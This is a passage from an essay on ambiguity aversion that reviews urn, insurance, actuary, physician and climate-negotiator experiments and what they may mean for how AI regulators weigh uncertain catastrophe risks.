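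Supporters of expected utility can answer the charge that any single probability is arbitrary by proposing an accepted procedure for choosing one. Governments already set some contested numbers this way, such as the value they place on preventing a death when they assess a new road. After a public debate, a legislature could set the weights on different experts' estimates of AI risk and revise them as evidence arrived. Citizens who disagreed with the resulting probability could still accept that the procedure was fair. The agency could then maximise expected utility without claiming that the evidence had settled the probability.

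## Laboratory experiments with students and the general public

Ambiguity aversion matters for AI regulation only if people show it in situations like the regulator's, whether or not it is rational. Since Ellsberg questioned his colleagues, researchers have run hundreds of experiments on it, many with real money and most with students. They regularly find aversion when people have about an even chance of winning a prize. Results for losses and unlikely events are much more mixed. None of the experiments described here was about AI.

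### Measuring attitudes to ambiguity

The simplest method is Ellsberg's own. Experimenters offer a bet with known odds and a comparable bet with unknown odds, and count how many people choose each. One choice does not show how strong a preference is, and people who are indifferent still have to pick a bet. To identify people who are not indifferent, experimenters can make the bet with unknown odds pay slightly more, say €10.20 instead of €10. Only someone who dislikes the unknown odds will give up the extra 20 cents. Jabarian (2022) reports that people may avoid ambiguity even when the known risk is objectively worse.

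A matching probability measures the strength of the preference. Suppose a bag holds red and blue chips in an unknown proportion, and Emma thinks a bet on red is exactly as good as a bet with a known 42% chance of winning the same prize. Her matching probability is 42%, which is 8 percentage points below an even chance, so she is ambiguity averse. If the bet were over a loss, an ambiguity-averse person's matching probability would be above 50%, because they will accept a higher known chance of losing to avoid an unknown one. Experimenters usually find the matching probability with a list of choices in which the known chance rises step by step, and the range of chances listed can influence the answers. The method also assumes that people value money in the same way whether or not they know the odds.

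The third measure, the certainty equivalent, is the guaranteed sum that a person values as much as a bet. Ben's prices in the first section, $50 for the known urn and $40 for the unknown one, were certainty equivalents. They are easy to understand and do not require that assumption about money. But researchers measure ambiguity aversion as the gap between two prices, so an error in either price distorts the result. People may also set the two prices at different times, and aversion tends to be weaker when they do not compare the bets side by side.

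In all three methods, suspicion can look like ambiguity aversion, since participants may think the experimenter has rigged the unknown bag. Many experimenters therefore let participants choose their own winning colour.

### Thirty countries

*Off the Charts* (l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues, 2018) makes the widest comparison, giving the same tasks to 2,939 students in 30 countries. One urn held eight balls numbered 1 to 8. The other also held eight balls with numbers from 1 to 8, but some numbers could be missing and others repeated. The students stated certainty equivalents for bets that could win or lose them about €20.

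The average student was ambiguity averse for gains in every country. Across the whole sample, students gave up the equivalent of about 8 percentage points of winning probability to avoid the unknown urn. For losses, the figure was only about 3 points. Students' attitudes towards ambiguous losses were not statistically distinguishable from neutral in Peru, Tunisia and the UK, and Nigerian students preferred the unknown urn when they faced losses.

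Students in richer countries were more averse to ambiguity when bets involved gains. Age, sex, grades, field of study and cultural attitudes together accounted for less than 4% of the variation between individuals. Much of the remaining variation may be noise. When students priced two almost identical pairs of bets, the correlation between their answers was 0.24 for unlikely wins and 0.53 for likely ones.

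People may answer more consistently when the uncertainty is more familiar. Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022), in *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, questioned a broad sample of the population six times about financial markets and climate change. Attitudes to ambiguity differed greatly from person to person but were stable over time and largely stable across the two topics.

### Gains, losses and unlikely events

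*Ambiguity attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) reviewed the experiments and found mixed evidence on what strengthens or weakens ambiguity aversion. Many researchers have reported that people avoid unknown odds for moderately likely gains and unlikely losses, but seek them for unlikely gains and moderately likely losses. However, earlier studies used such different methods that the methods themselves could have produced some of the differences in their results.

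Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann therefore tested all these cases with one design in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (2015). They assigned each of 501 participants to one of seven conditions. Participants first received €20 and chose a personal colour before learning what it was for. They then chose between a bag of 100 chips in unknown colour proportions and a bag with known proportions. With two possible colours, the chance of drawing a participant's colour was around 50%, and with ten it was around 10%. Afterwards, participants completed a list of nine choices that revealed their matching probabilities.

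| Bet | Chose the unknown bag | Median matching probability | Close to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% | 48% | 63% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 53% | 78% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 12% | 70% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 9% | 67% |
| 50% chance of losing €10, otherwise win €10 | 34% | 53% | 82% |
| 10% chance of losing €10, otherwise win €10 | 58% | 12% | 67% |
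| 10% chance of winning €10, otherwise lose €10 | 67% | 12% | 81% |

The first row shows the usual aversion to ambiguity for moderately likely gains, though the effect is small. In the four conditions with only gains or only losses, 150 of the 289 participants chose the unknown bag, so there was no general aversion. When people could either win or lose €10, they avoided the unknown bag if the chances were even and preferred it if they would probably lose.

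Kocher and colleagues counted people as close to neutral if their matching probability was within one step of the real chance on the list. With a 50% chance, that group could include someone whose true matching probability was 46%. The results therefore show that strong aversion is uncommon, but many people counted as neutral may have been slightly averse. The final version of the paper has a milder title, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*.

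### Unlikely losses

An AI catastrophe is most like the unlikely loss in the fourth row of the table. Earlier research suggests that people would avoid unknown odds in this case, but 46 of the 73 participants chose the bag with unknown odds.

The total combines a majority who were nearly indifferent with a minority who strongly disliked the unknown bag. Of the 48 people who were close to neutral, 39 chose the unknown bag, compared with only seven of the other 25. The median matching probability among those 25 was about 15%, so a typical member of this group would accept a known 15% chance of losing €20 to avoid an unknown chance of around 10%.

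The layout of the list may have exaggerated this dislike. The list ran from 1% to 25%, with five options above 10% and only three below, so careless answers would tend to look like aversion to unknown losses. The direct choice between bags did not have this problem and also suggested aversion, but 25 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

Other evidence supports aversion. Kocher and colleagues list eight earlier studies that covered both gains and losses at high and low probabilities, and five of them reported the fourfold pattern. In the 30-country data, aversion to unknown losses was strongest when the loss was least likely. In a straight-line fit to those data, it falls from about 7 percentage points for a one-in-eight chance of losing to close to zero for a seven-in-eight chance.

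On balance, people seem somewhat averse to unknown odds of an unlikely loss, but a regulator should not assume that everyone is.

### Treating unknown chances as closer to 50%

Much of the fourfold pattern may come from a tendency called likelihood insensitivity. People respond too little to differences between unknown chances and treat them all as if they were closer to the middle. Suppose someone moves every unknown chance one fifth of the way towards 50%:

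treated chance = *p* + 0.2 × (50% − *p*)

A person who is insensitive to ambiguity treats unknown chances as closer to 50% than they are. For example, an unknown chance of about 10% might feel like 18%, and one of about 90% like 82%. This person will prefer a bag with an unknown chance of about 10% to one with a known 10% chance if the draw could win a prize, and will avoid it if the draw could bring a loss. At 90%, both preferences reverse. At 50%, insensitivity has no effect, so it cannot explain why people prefer the known urn in Ellsberg's two-urn experiment. Researchers therefore usually measure it separately from ambiguity aversion.

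l'Haridon and colleagues found insensitivity in nearly every country. For gains, the fitted aversion rises from about 2 percentage points at a one-in-eight chance of winning to about 15 points at seven in eight.

The two attitudes could affect AI policy differently. Insensitivity leads people to give more weight to unlikely benefits as well as unlikely harms. An official who moved every unknown chance a fifth of the way towards 50% would treat a 1% chance of catastrophe as 10.8%, which is enough in the licensing example to change the best option from allowing the system to a staged release. The same official would also treat a 1% chance that AI will cure a major disease as 10.8%. Economists usually regard insensitivity as a limit on people's understanding of uncertainty, so practice with probabilities might reduce it. A considered dislike of unknown odds could persist regardless of practice.

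### Ambiguity and compound risk

People may also avoid the unknown urn because it reminds them of a compound risk, a complicated gamble with two or more stages, all with known probabilities. To "reduce" a compound risk, a person multiplies and adds those probabilities to get one overall chance of winning.

*Ellsberg Revisited* (Halevy, 2007) compared attitudes to compound risk and ambiguity using four urns of ten balls. The first held five red and five black balls, and the second held an unknown mixture. For the third, a randomly drawn ticket numbered from 0 to 10 set the number of red balls. The fourth was equally likely to be all red or all black. A bet on either colour had a 50% chance of winning for every urn except the second, where the chance was unknown.

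In all, 142 students chose colours and named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A computer then made a random offer, which they had to accept if it was above their price. This gave them a good reason to answer honestly. With a $20 prize, their average prices were $8.37 for the five-and-five urn, $6.66 for the unknown urn, $7.25 for the urn with the ticket draw and $7.74 for the urn with one colour.

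Only 23 students gave all three 50% urns the same price, and 22 of them gave the unknown urn that price too. Of the 119 who gave the 50% urns different prices, 113 also priced the unknown urn differently from the five-and-five urn. Halevy concluded that a theory of ambiguity aversion should also explain why people fail to reduce compound risks to single probabilities. If that failure is a mistake and also causes the aversion, much of what looks like a response to limited evidence could be the result of errors in calculating probabilities.

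The link may be weaker than it appears from these numbers. Both comparisons use the price of the five-and-five urn, so one careless answer there can make a student seem both ambiguity averse and unable to reduce compound risk. Also, 17 of the 22 consistent students simply named half the prize for every urn, but the association remained when Halevy left them out.

*Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015) repeated the test with 115 students and a €50 prize. Four of the 17 students who reduced compound risks were still ambiguity averse, and 17 of the 30 ambiguity-neutral students did not reduce them. The four were all advanced engineering students at an elite school. Among engineers, 20% were ambiguity neutral, compared with 37.5% of other students. Four people are thin evidence, but they show that some people who reduce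 compound risks still dislike unknown odds. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an experiment with students and policymakers, found that most participants reduced compound risks when the probabilities were simple enough.

### How random payment can hide aversion

Experimenters often ask many questions and pay for one chosen at random. This is cheaper than paying for every answer, but the random draw can act as a hedge, like Raiffa's coin. If one question offers a bet on red and another a bet on blue, an ambiguity-averse person who notices the hedge can safely choose the unknown bag both times.

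Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, tested whether this happens. In one group, each person picked a colour and made a single choice between €10 if the known bag produced that colour and €10.20 if the unknown bag did. Half chose the known bag. Other groups made the choice for both colours, and a die decided which answer counted. In these groups, only 25% to 29% chose the known bag for both. Rolling the die before rather than after the draw from the bags made no clear difference, although some theories predict that only a later roll provides a hedge.

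Baillon and colleagues infer that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants treated the whole experiment as one gamble, but their results allow another explanation. In the two groups that answered just two questions, exactly half chose the known bag for red, the same share as in the single-choice group, while only 36% chose it for blue. Some people may have wanted variety or answered one question by mistake, and either would have kept them from being counted as ambiguity-averse. The four possible combinations of answers occurred at rates too unequal for everyone to have been choosing at random. In a smaller follow-up, random payment reduced measured aversion by only 11 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

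Random payment therefore probably hides some aversion, but it is hard to tell how much. Random payment is unlikely to explain the neutrality that Kocher and colleagues found, because their participants kept one colour throughout and could not combine opposite bets.

### Choices in two stages

In the yellow-ball example, ambiguity-averse people abandoned their plans after hearing news. Caferra, Hey and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, looked for this inconsistency among 116 economics students in Italy. In each of 35 problems, a student divided a sum worth €20 between "left" and "right". A random move kept one part, which the student divided again before a second random move determined the payout. An animated box of coloured squares gave the students a rough idea of the odds. Half of the students played for money.

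The researchers classified each student as one of four types, according to which best fitted the student's choices. Myopic people treat each stage as if it were the last. Resolute people make a plan and keep to it. Sophisticated people foresee any later change of mind and allow for it. The fourth type maximises expected utility, so their plans and later choices do not conflict.

| Type | Paid students | Unpaid students |
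|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 57% | 67% |
| Resolute | 36% | 24% |
| Myopic | 5% | 9% |
| Sophisticated | 2% | 0% |

Few students were myopic, which suggests that people who unintentionally make inconsistent choices may be fairly rare. The split among the other types is less reliable. When Caferra and colleagues tested their method on simulated choices, it recognised every myopic chooser but only half of the expected utility maximisers, and it labelled 38% of the maximisers as resolute. The numbers of paid and unpaid students of each type differed by seven or fewer, which is weak evidence that money changed how the students chose.

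The experiment also did not let students refuse information, so it cannot show whether an ambiguity-averse agency would avoid a safety test, as the maxmin regulator did in the previous section.

### From urns to catastrophes

These experiments show that many people react to missing probabilities even when nothing important is at stake. The reaction did not disappear when Halevy raised the prize from $2 to $20, and the average discount for the unknown urn went from 17% to 20%. However, L'Haridon and colleagues cite research in which doubling the stakes led people to seek unknown odds for unlikely gains. All these sums are small, so we can learn little from them about how people respond to the prospect of mass deaths.

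Losses are particularly hard to study because experimenters can't ethically impose ruinous ones on participants. Kocher and colleagues gave people €20 and then put that money at risk, so the worst outcome was giving it back. The lowest chance of loss in their experiment was about 10%, and in the 30-country study it was 12.5%. The LEAP experts' median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were no higher than 1%. Applying the laboratory results to such small chances means assuming that the pattern continues far below any probability these experimenters tested.

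Trautmann and van de Kuilen found mixed evidence that experimental measures of ambiguity attitudes predict behaviour outside the laboratory. In one large field study in India, which l'Haridon and colleagues cite, ambiguity aversion did not correlate with whether people bought insurance.

An AI catastrophe may be irreversible, whereas someone who loses an urn bet can bet again the next day. A cautious regulator might therefore want to delay the release of an AI system to keep its options open, even if it were neutral towards ambiguity. Urn experiments that give participants no option to wait cannot distinguish this motive from a dislike of unknown odds.

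Participants also bet only for themselves, whereas an AI regulator imposes risks on millions of people. Most of these experiments offered an option with known odds, which a regulator may not have.

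## Experiments with policymakers and risk professionals

Most of the experiments described so far used students, who may react to unknown odds differently from officials and the experts who advise them. Researchers have run similar tests, none of them about AI, with actuaries, insurers, physicians and delegates to a climate conference. On average these groups disliked ambiguity too, and the actuaries disliked it as much as students did despite their training in probability.

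### Four urns at a climate conference

Berger and Bosetti ran their experiment at COP21, the United Nations climate conference in Paris in December 2015. They interviewed 80 people from 49 countries, including 43 government negotiators, three of whom led their countries' delegations. The others included 19 representatives of non-governmental organisations, 10 researchers and four people from the private sector. Some of the results first circulated in *Ellsberg Re-revisited*, so the two papers do not count as separate evidence.

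In interviews of about 15 minutes, participants compared an urn with known contents to three others:

| Urn | Contents | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 50 red and 50 black balls | Risk |
| Coin | All red or all black, depending on the toss of a fair coin | Compound risk |
| Experts | All red according to one expert, all black according to another | Model uncertainty |
| Unknown | 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion | Ambiguity |

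For each pair, participants chose a colour to bet on in each urn. They then said which urn they would rather bet on, or that they had no preference. A correct bet paid €50, but only one participant in 50 would play for real money, so a bet with even odds was worth about 50 cents on average. For comparison, 189 students at Bocconi University in Italy made the same choices in a laboratory. Their prize was €15, and every student played one randomly selected choice for real money.

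Of the 80 policymakers, 46 (57.5%) preferred the known urn to the unknown one, 22 (27.5%) had no preference and 12 (15%) preferred the unknown urn. Ambiguity aversion was more common among the students, at 133 of 189 (70.4%). The cause of the gap is unclear. The policymakers were used to working with conflicting climate projections, which may have made them more tolerant of unknown odds, but the two groups also differed in age, nationality and the chance of being paid, and two thirds of the students had taken classes on decisions under uncertainty.

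### Two experts who flatly disagree

The coin urn and the experts urn each seem to be either all red or all black. The coin makes the two possibilities equally likely, so a bet on either colour has a 50% chance of winning, as it does with the known urn. With the experts urn, nobody knows how likely each expert is to be right. Someone who treats the coin urn and the known urn as equally good but avoids the experts urn has no trouble with the arithmetic and seems to dislike not knowing the odds.

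Policymakers' attitudes to the experts urn predicted their ambiguity aversion much better than their attitudes to the coin urn did:

| Policymakers who | Number | Of these, ambiguity averse |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the known urn to the coin urn | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| Did not | 56 | 28 (50%) |
| Preferred the known urn to the experts urn | 41 | 34 (83%) |
| Did not | 39 | 12 (31%) |

Berger and Bosetti also used attitudes to the experts urn and the coin urn together to predict who would be neutral towards ambiguity. People who were indifferent between the known urn and the experts urn had 14 times the odds of being neutral. Once the researchers accounted for this, attitudes to the coin urn made no clear difference.

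This comparison favours the experts urn, though, because both it and the unknown urn lack stated odds. The instructions described the experts as experienced, with excellent track records, but a participant who ignored the experts was effectively looking at a second unknown urn. The strong link may partly reflect people giving consistent answers to two nearly identical questions.

The 41 policymakers who treated the coin urn and the known urn as equally good provide better evidence, because they handled the compound risk correctly. Of these, 22 still preferred the known urn to the unknown one, as did 93 of the 134 students who passed the same test. An inability to combine probabilities is not a convincing explanation for their preference.

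Todesco's press summary for the university, *Policy Makers React to Ambiguity Like Other Humans Do*, begins by claiming that the elites who work on climate policy "do not act rationally". It then quotes Bosetti, who attributes their preferences to a dislike of unknown probabilities, not to irrationality. The paper is more cautious than either statement. It argues that ambiguity aversion need not come from a mistake in calculation, which leaves open whether the aversion is reasonable. The objections about refusing free information, for instance, apply equally to people who are good at arithmetic.

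### Negotiators and other delegates

The paper uses "policymaker" in a broad sense that includes campaigners and academics who had access to only some of the discussions. This matters because the negotiators handled the coin urn quite differently from everyone else:

| Group | Indifferent between known and coin urns | Indifferent between known and unknown urns |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators | 15 of 43 (35%) | 13 of 43 (30%) |
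| Other participants | 26 of 37 (70%) | 9 of 37 (24%) |
| From OECD countries | 31 of 42 (74%) | 12 of 42 (29%) |
| From other countries | 10 of 36 (28%) | 9 of 36 (25%) |

Participants' nationality strongly predicted how they treated the compound risk, but not whether they were neutral towards ambiguity. Part of the gap between negotiators and other participants may therefore reflect nationality, since only 37% of the negotiators came from countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compared with 73% of the others.

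Berger and Bosetti found that most people can handle simple compound risks, but this was true of only 41 of the 80 policymakers, and it was not true of most negotiators. Of the 30 negotiators who were averse or attracted to ambiguity, 23 also had a preference between the known urn and the coin urn. Of the 28 other participants who were not neutral towards ambiguity, only 11 had such a preference. The case that policymakers' ambiguity aversion is not a mistake therefore depends largely on people who were not negotiating for a government.

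Skill with numbers may explain some of the difference. Earlier in the interview, participants had seen climate models' projections of global temperatures in 2100 and given their own forecasts. Berger and Bosetti classed people as more sophisticated if their forecasts stayed close to the projections. Of the 39 more sophisticated participants, 26 were indifferent between the known urn and the coin urn, compared with 14 of the 40 others. The measure is crude, because someone who understood the projections but distrusted them would count as less sophisticated.

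Bosetti, Weber and colleagues studied responses to the forecasts in a separate paper, *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*. Participants gave the projections less weight than their own earlier beliefs. They revised those beliefs further towards the projections when they saw individual models' estimates as well as a statistical range. People who advise AI regulators could test whether regulators respond to experts' forecasts in the same way.

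### Actuaries and the arithmetic explanation

Actuaries calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, so they should be much less likely than most people to avoid a bet because the probabilities confuse them. In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti compared 84 people at the 2018 International Congress of Actuaries in Berlin with 125 social science students at Bocconi. The actuaries had an average of 13 years of relevant experience, and 90% had at least a master's degree.

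Participants bet on the colour of a card from various decks and stated their certainty equivalent for each bet. A correct bet paid actuaries €200 and students €20. The researchers paid every student for one choice, but only one actuary in ten.

They measured how much less a person valued each bet than a bet on a deck that was half red and half black. Someone who values the bet on the half-and-half deck at €100 and another bet at €81 has a premium of 19% for the second bet. The average premiums were:

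| Deck | Actuaries | Students |
|---|---|---|
| All red or all black, with equal chances | −0.7% | 1.0% |
| 25% red or 75% red, with equal chances | 2.3% | 13.6% |
| All red or all black, with unknown chances | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| 25% red or 75% red, with unknown chances | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| Red and black in an unknown proportion | 19.0% | 19.1% |

The bet in the second row requires the most arithmetic of any with known odds, because a bettor has to average a 25% chance and a 75% chance to get 50%. Students heavily discounted this bet, while the actuaries' small premium could be due to chance. In the last row, the classic Ellsberg case, the two groups' results are practically identical.

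Halevy had found that students who were averse to ambiguity usually also mispriced compound risks, which suggested that the same mistake caused both. If that were the whole explanation, people who no longer made the mistake should also no longer avoid unknown odds. The actuaries' compound-risk premium was about a sixth of the students', but their ambiguity premium was no smaller. The two premiums were also much less correlated among actuaries (0.11) than among students (0.48).

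Although the averages were equal, actuaries were much more likely than students to be neutral toward ambiguity. The paper's counts imply that 39 of 74 actuaries charged no premium for any of the three ambiguous decks, compared with 16 of 112 students, excluding the 10 actuaries and 13 students who gave inconsistent answers. If about half the actuaries were neutral, the others must have charged an average premium of roughly 40% for the unknown deck. Training in probability may make neutrality more common, or people who are neutral may be more likely to become actuaries.

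The actuaries' attitudes to compound risk and to ambiguity were still connected. Of the 21 who valued a compound risk differently from the simple one, 20 were not neutral towards ambiguity, compared with only about 15 of the 53 who valued the compound risks correctly. Those 15 are the clearest evidence that a person can be good at probability and still react to unknown odds.

This suggests that hiring AI regulators with better quantitative training would probably reduce confusion about complicated risks, but an agency's staff might still disagree about how to treat a danger of unknown probability. A team drawn from these actuaries would include some people who ignored the ambiguity entirely and others who would give up a large share of a bet's value to avoid it.

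### What insurers charge when forecasters disagree

Insurers price unlikely losses, so their decisions resemble those about AI risks more than bets with even odds do. In *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, Cabantous (2007) surveyed 78 members of the French Institute of Actuaries and found that they charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain. They charged most when forecasters disagreed, and less when forecasters agreed on an imprecise estimate.

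In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) put similar questions to 80 people who worked for US insurers, about two thirds of them actuaries. Each imagined insuring 1,000 homes against fire, flood or hurricane, with severe damage to a home costing the insurer $100,000. Two modelling firms supplied the annual probability of damage. In the known case, both said 1%. In the vague case, both said it lay between 0.5% and 2%. In the conflict case, one firm was confident that it was 0.5% and the other was confident that it was 2%.

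Participants then gave the lowest annual premium they would charge for each home, excluding administrative costs. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
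| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Insurers charged 25% more for a vague probability than for a known one, and 30% more when the firms disagreed. Cabantous and colleagues interpret this as ambiguity aversion, but much of the increase could come from simple averaging. An insurer who gave 0.5% and 2% equal weight would estimate the probability at 1.25% instead of 1%, and so expect to lose $1,250 per home instead of $1,000. When the probability was known, insurers charged 28% more than the expected loss. The same markup on $1,250 gives about $1,600, almost exactly what they charged for the vague range.

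The paper includes a check based on the ordinary average, but it uses an expected loss of $1,125 instead of the correct $1,250, so the extra charge for ambiguity looks $125 larger than it was.

Median premiums give more support to ambiguity aversion. The median was $1,000 in the known case, equal to the expected loss. It was $1,500 in the vague case and $1,925 in the conflict case, 20% and 54% above $1,250.

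Even an ambiguity-neutral insurer might have reason to charge more when the probability of a loss is uncertain. If house fires are independent and the annual chance is known to be 1%, an insurer with 1,000 customers expects about ten claims and will rarely see 20. If the chance is either 0.5% or 2%, the insurer should expect either about five claims or about 20, because a mistake about the probability applies to every home at once. This makes the total cost harder to predict, and a risk-averse insurer will charge for that. An AI regulator has a similar problem when millions of people use the same system, because an error in the system's estimated failure rate applies to all of them.

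### Vague agreement or open conflict

The American insurers did not clearly share the French actuaries' dislike of conflict. Across all three hazards, they charged only 4.5% more when the firms disagreed than when both gave the same range, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Conflict raised the premium for floods and hurricanes, but not statistically significantly. It lowered the premium for fires, and this difference was just significant.

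Cabantous and colleagues had expected insurers to blame conflicting forecasts on incompetence and charge more. When the forecasting firms disagreed about fires, 11 of 25 participants thought at least one firm had done its work badly, compared with four of 26 when both firms estimated 1%. But fire was the only hazard for which insurers charged less when forecasts conflicted than when they were vague, so distrust of the forecasters cannot fully explain the premiums.

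Participants' expectations also depended on the hazard. Insurers have long records of house fires, and 18 of 25 participants found it unusual for two firms to disagree about them. Hurricanes are harder to model, and 15 of 29 participants found something unusual when both firms gave the same exact figure, a slightly higher share than the 12 of 26 who found disagreement unusual.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe resemble hurricane forecasts more than fire forecasts, because they depend heavily on the forecaster's model of the future. If regulators think as these insurers did, they might be more suspicious of a panel that agreed on a precise probability than of one that openly disagreed. However, the insurers were responding to hypothetical cases with no money at stake.

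### Physicians at the start of a pandemic

In April 2020, physicians had almost no past data on COVID-19, a new danger within their profession. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are physicians rational under ambiguity?*, recruited 127 American physicians and 130 other Americans and offered them $10 bets on the daily number of confirmed COVID-19 cases in the United States and on the Dow Jones stock market index.

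These bets have no obvious 50% benchmark, so the researchers asked for matching probabilities for both an event and its opposite. Someone might regard a bet that daily cases will rise by more than 10% as equal to a known 30% chance, and a bet that they will not as equal to a known 55% chance. These two figures add up to 85%, whereas an ambiguity-neutral person's would add up to 100%, whatever that person expected to happen. For COVID-19, the physicians' figures added up to about 83% on average and the other participants' to about 87%, so both groups were modestly averse to ambiguity, with no clear difference between them.

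Both groups distinguished poorly between likely and unlikely events. The researchers divided the possible changes in case numbers into three ranges and offered bets on either one range or two. An ambiguity-neutral person's matching probabilities would be 33 percentage points higher on average for the two-range bets. The physicians' were only about seven points higher, and the other participants' about five. This is the same likelihood insensitivity that students show in urn experiments.

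Physicians were clearly less insensitive than other participants when they bet on the stock market, but not when they bet on the pandemic. Gao and colleagues infer that medical expertise did little to reduce insensitivity when the disease was new. They could not recruit enough infectious disease specialists to test them separately. A physician who predicts case counts poorly may also still judge treatments well. The experiment took place when many physicians were under severe pressure, which can itself increase insensitivity.

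If AI experts have the same weakness, they may not distinguish adequately between a 1% danger and a 10% danger, even in their own field. That would be a greater problem for a regulator than modest ambiguity aversion, because the regulator could adjust for a consistent dislike of unknown odds but could not recover distinctions the experts never made.

### Nobody has tested AI regulators

No published experiment appears to have measured the ambiguity attitudes of AI regulators. Recent studies of other officials cover related subjects. Ambuehl and co-authors found in an experiment that German legislators give more weight to avoiding people's least favoured options than to providing their most favoured ones. The experiment dealt with conflicts between people's preferences rather than unknown probabilities. *Are Public Managers More Risk Averse* found that public-sector managers were no more averse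 to risk, and no more attached to the status quo, than private-company managers.

A 2025 eye-tracking experiment recorded how civil servants read about a purchasing decision. They concentrated more on the uncertainties that nobody could quantify when figures for the measurable ones were present, although the researchers had expected the figures to distract them. This is mildly encouraging for agencies that publish both kinds of information about AI, but it does not show whether the readers preferred options with known odds.

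Assuming that AI regulators resemble the delegates in Paris would be risky. With 80 participants, the margin of error puts the share of ambiguity-averse policymakers between about 47% and 68%. That range assumes a random sample, but Berger and Bosetti interviewed volunteers. The American insurers also volunteered, in response to announcements by their trade associations, and nobody knows how many ignored the invitation. People who agree to answer questions about probability are probably more comfortable with numbers than colleagues who decline.

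Occupations may also attract people with different attitudes to ambiguity. Åstebro, Fossen and Gutierrez (2026) found that entrepreneurs with incorporated businesses were less ambiguity averse than employees. If this holds in the AI industry, the founders of AI companies may be less ambiguity averse than the officials who supervise them, and they could disagree about a release even when they accept the same evidence.

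The psychologists Chip Heath and Amos Tversky argued in 1991 that people avoid ambiguous bets partly because they feel incompetent to judge them. An AI specialist at a regulator might therefore tolerate more ambiguity about AI than about an urn, while a generalist might tolerate less, and an urn experiment would not measure this difference.

A more useful experiment would give officials who regulate AI hypothetical licensing cases. Some cases would state a single probability of serious harm, others a range on which experts agreed, and others two conflicting estimates. The average probability would have to be the same in every case, so that the officials' caution could not come from averaging, as the insurers' may have. The benefits would also need to vary, with some known precisely and others disputed. Otherwise the experiment would show whether officials dislike uncertain dangers but not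 how they treat uncertain benefits.

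## Choosing for others, in committees and under scrutiny

An AI regulator decides for the public, usually with colleagues, and can be blamed afterwards. Most participants in the experiments so far chose alone and only for themselves. Other experiments have varied these conditions, but none involved decisions about AI. Their best-supported finding is that people avoid unknown odds more when others can judge the outcome. The evidence on choosing for others is mixed, and voting in a group seems to make little difference.

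### Fear of looking foolish

A bad result is easier to excuse when the odds were known. Someone who loses a bet on the 50–50 urn was unlucky, but a person who loses on the unknown urn may look foolish, especially if hardly any of its balls were winners. People who expect this criticism may choose the known urn even if they don't mind unknown odds themselves.

*Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance* (Curley, Yates and Abrams, 1986) tested this idea and five rival explanations in five experiments. Only the expectation of being judged by others affected people's choices. Levati, Napel and Soraperra cite a 2009 study by Muthukrishnan, Wathieu and Xu in which people avoided ambiguity more if they knew that others would be present when they learned the true chance of winning. An inquiry after an AI accident could put officials in a similar position by revealing how dangerous the system had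 been.

In *Causes of ambiguity aversion*, Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker (2008) gave 41 students a hypothetical choice between a 50% chance of €15 and an unknown chance of €16. Nineteen of them first had to give their names and email addresses, because an economist might ask them to explain their choice. Fifteen of the 19 (79%) chose the known odds, compared with 11 of the other 22 (50%). The groups were small, and the difference is significant only in the one-sided test that the researchers used.

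Their main experiment removed the possibility of criticism by hiding which outcome counted as a win. Each of 140 students would receive one of two films on DVD. In an earlier survey, most people had strongly preferred one film or the other, but an observer could not easily guess which one a given person preferred. Half of the students told the experimenter their preference, and the rest kept it to themselves.

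The students then drew a card from one of two stacks and rolled a die to find out which film they had won. On every card in the known stack, each film won on three of the six numbers. On a card from the unknown stack, a film could win on anything from none of the numbers to all six. For some students, the unknown stack was also 50 cents cheaper. The numbers who chose the known stack were:

| Price of the unknown stack | Experimenter knew the preferred film | Experimenter did not know |
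|---|---|---|
| Same as the known stack | 26 of 40 (65%) | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| 50 cents cheaper | 13 of 30 (43%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |

When the experimenter could not tell winners from losers, the usual aversion to ambiguity disappeared, and most students chose the unknown stack even at the same price. Hiding their preferences also made it impossible to cheat the students, but this probably explains little of the difference, because all the students decided which symbol on the cards stood for which film, and the experimenter had nothing to gain from either result.

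In a third experiment, 63 people bet on urns after learning that the experimenter would read out their decisions to a small group. The half who scored higher on a questionnaire about fear of criticism said they would pay €2.91 more for the known urn than for the unknown one, compared with €1.28 more for the other half. These prices were hypothetical, and the two halves did not differ clearly in which urn they chose.

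Trautmann and colleagues suggest that ambiguity aversion may not exist at all without fear of criticism. One experiment with DVDs is limited evidence for such a broad claim. Yiu (2022), in *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986*, later repeated and extended parts of that 1986 study with 804 Americans online. Yiu found strong support for fear of judgement as a cause, but also for anticipated regret and for a suspicion that the unknown bet is biased against the chooser.

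In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, Chen tested an explanation close to Al-Najjar and Weinstein's, that people avoid the unknown urn because someone else knows more about it. When nobody else knew more about the urn, the participants preferred the ambiguous bet.

Berger and Bosetti interviewed the participants in their climate conference experiment. Given these results, some of the aversion they measured may have been a wish to look sensible in front of the interviewer.

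### Choosing for other people

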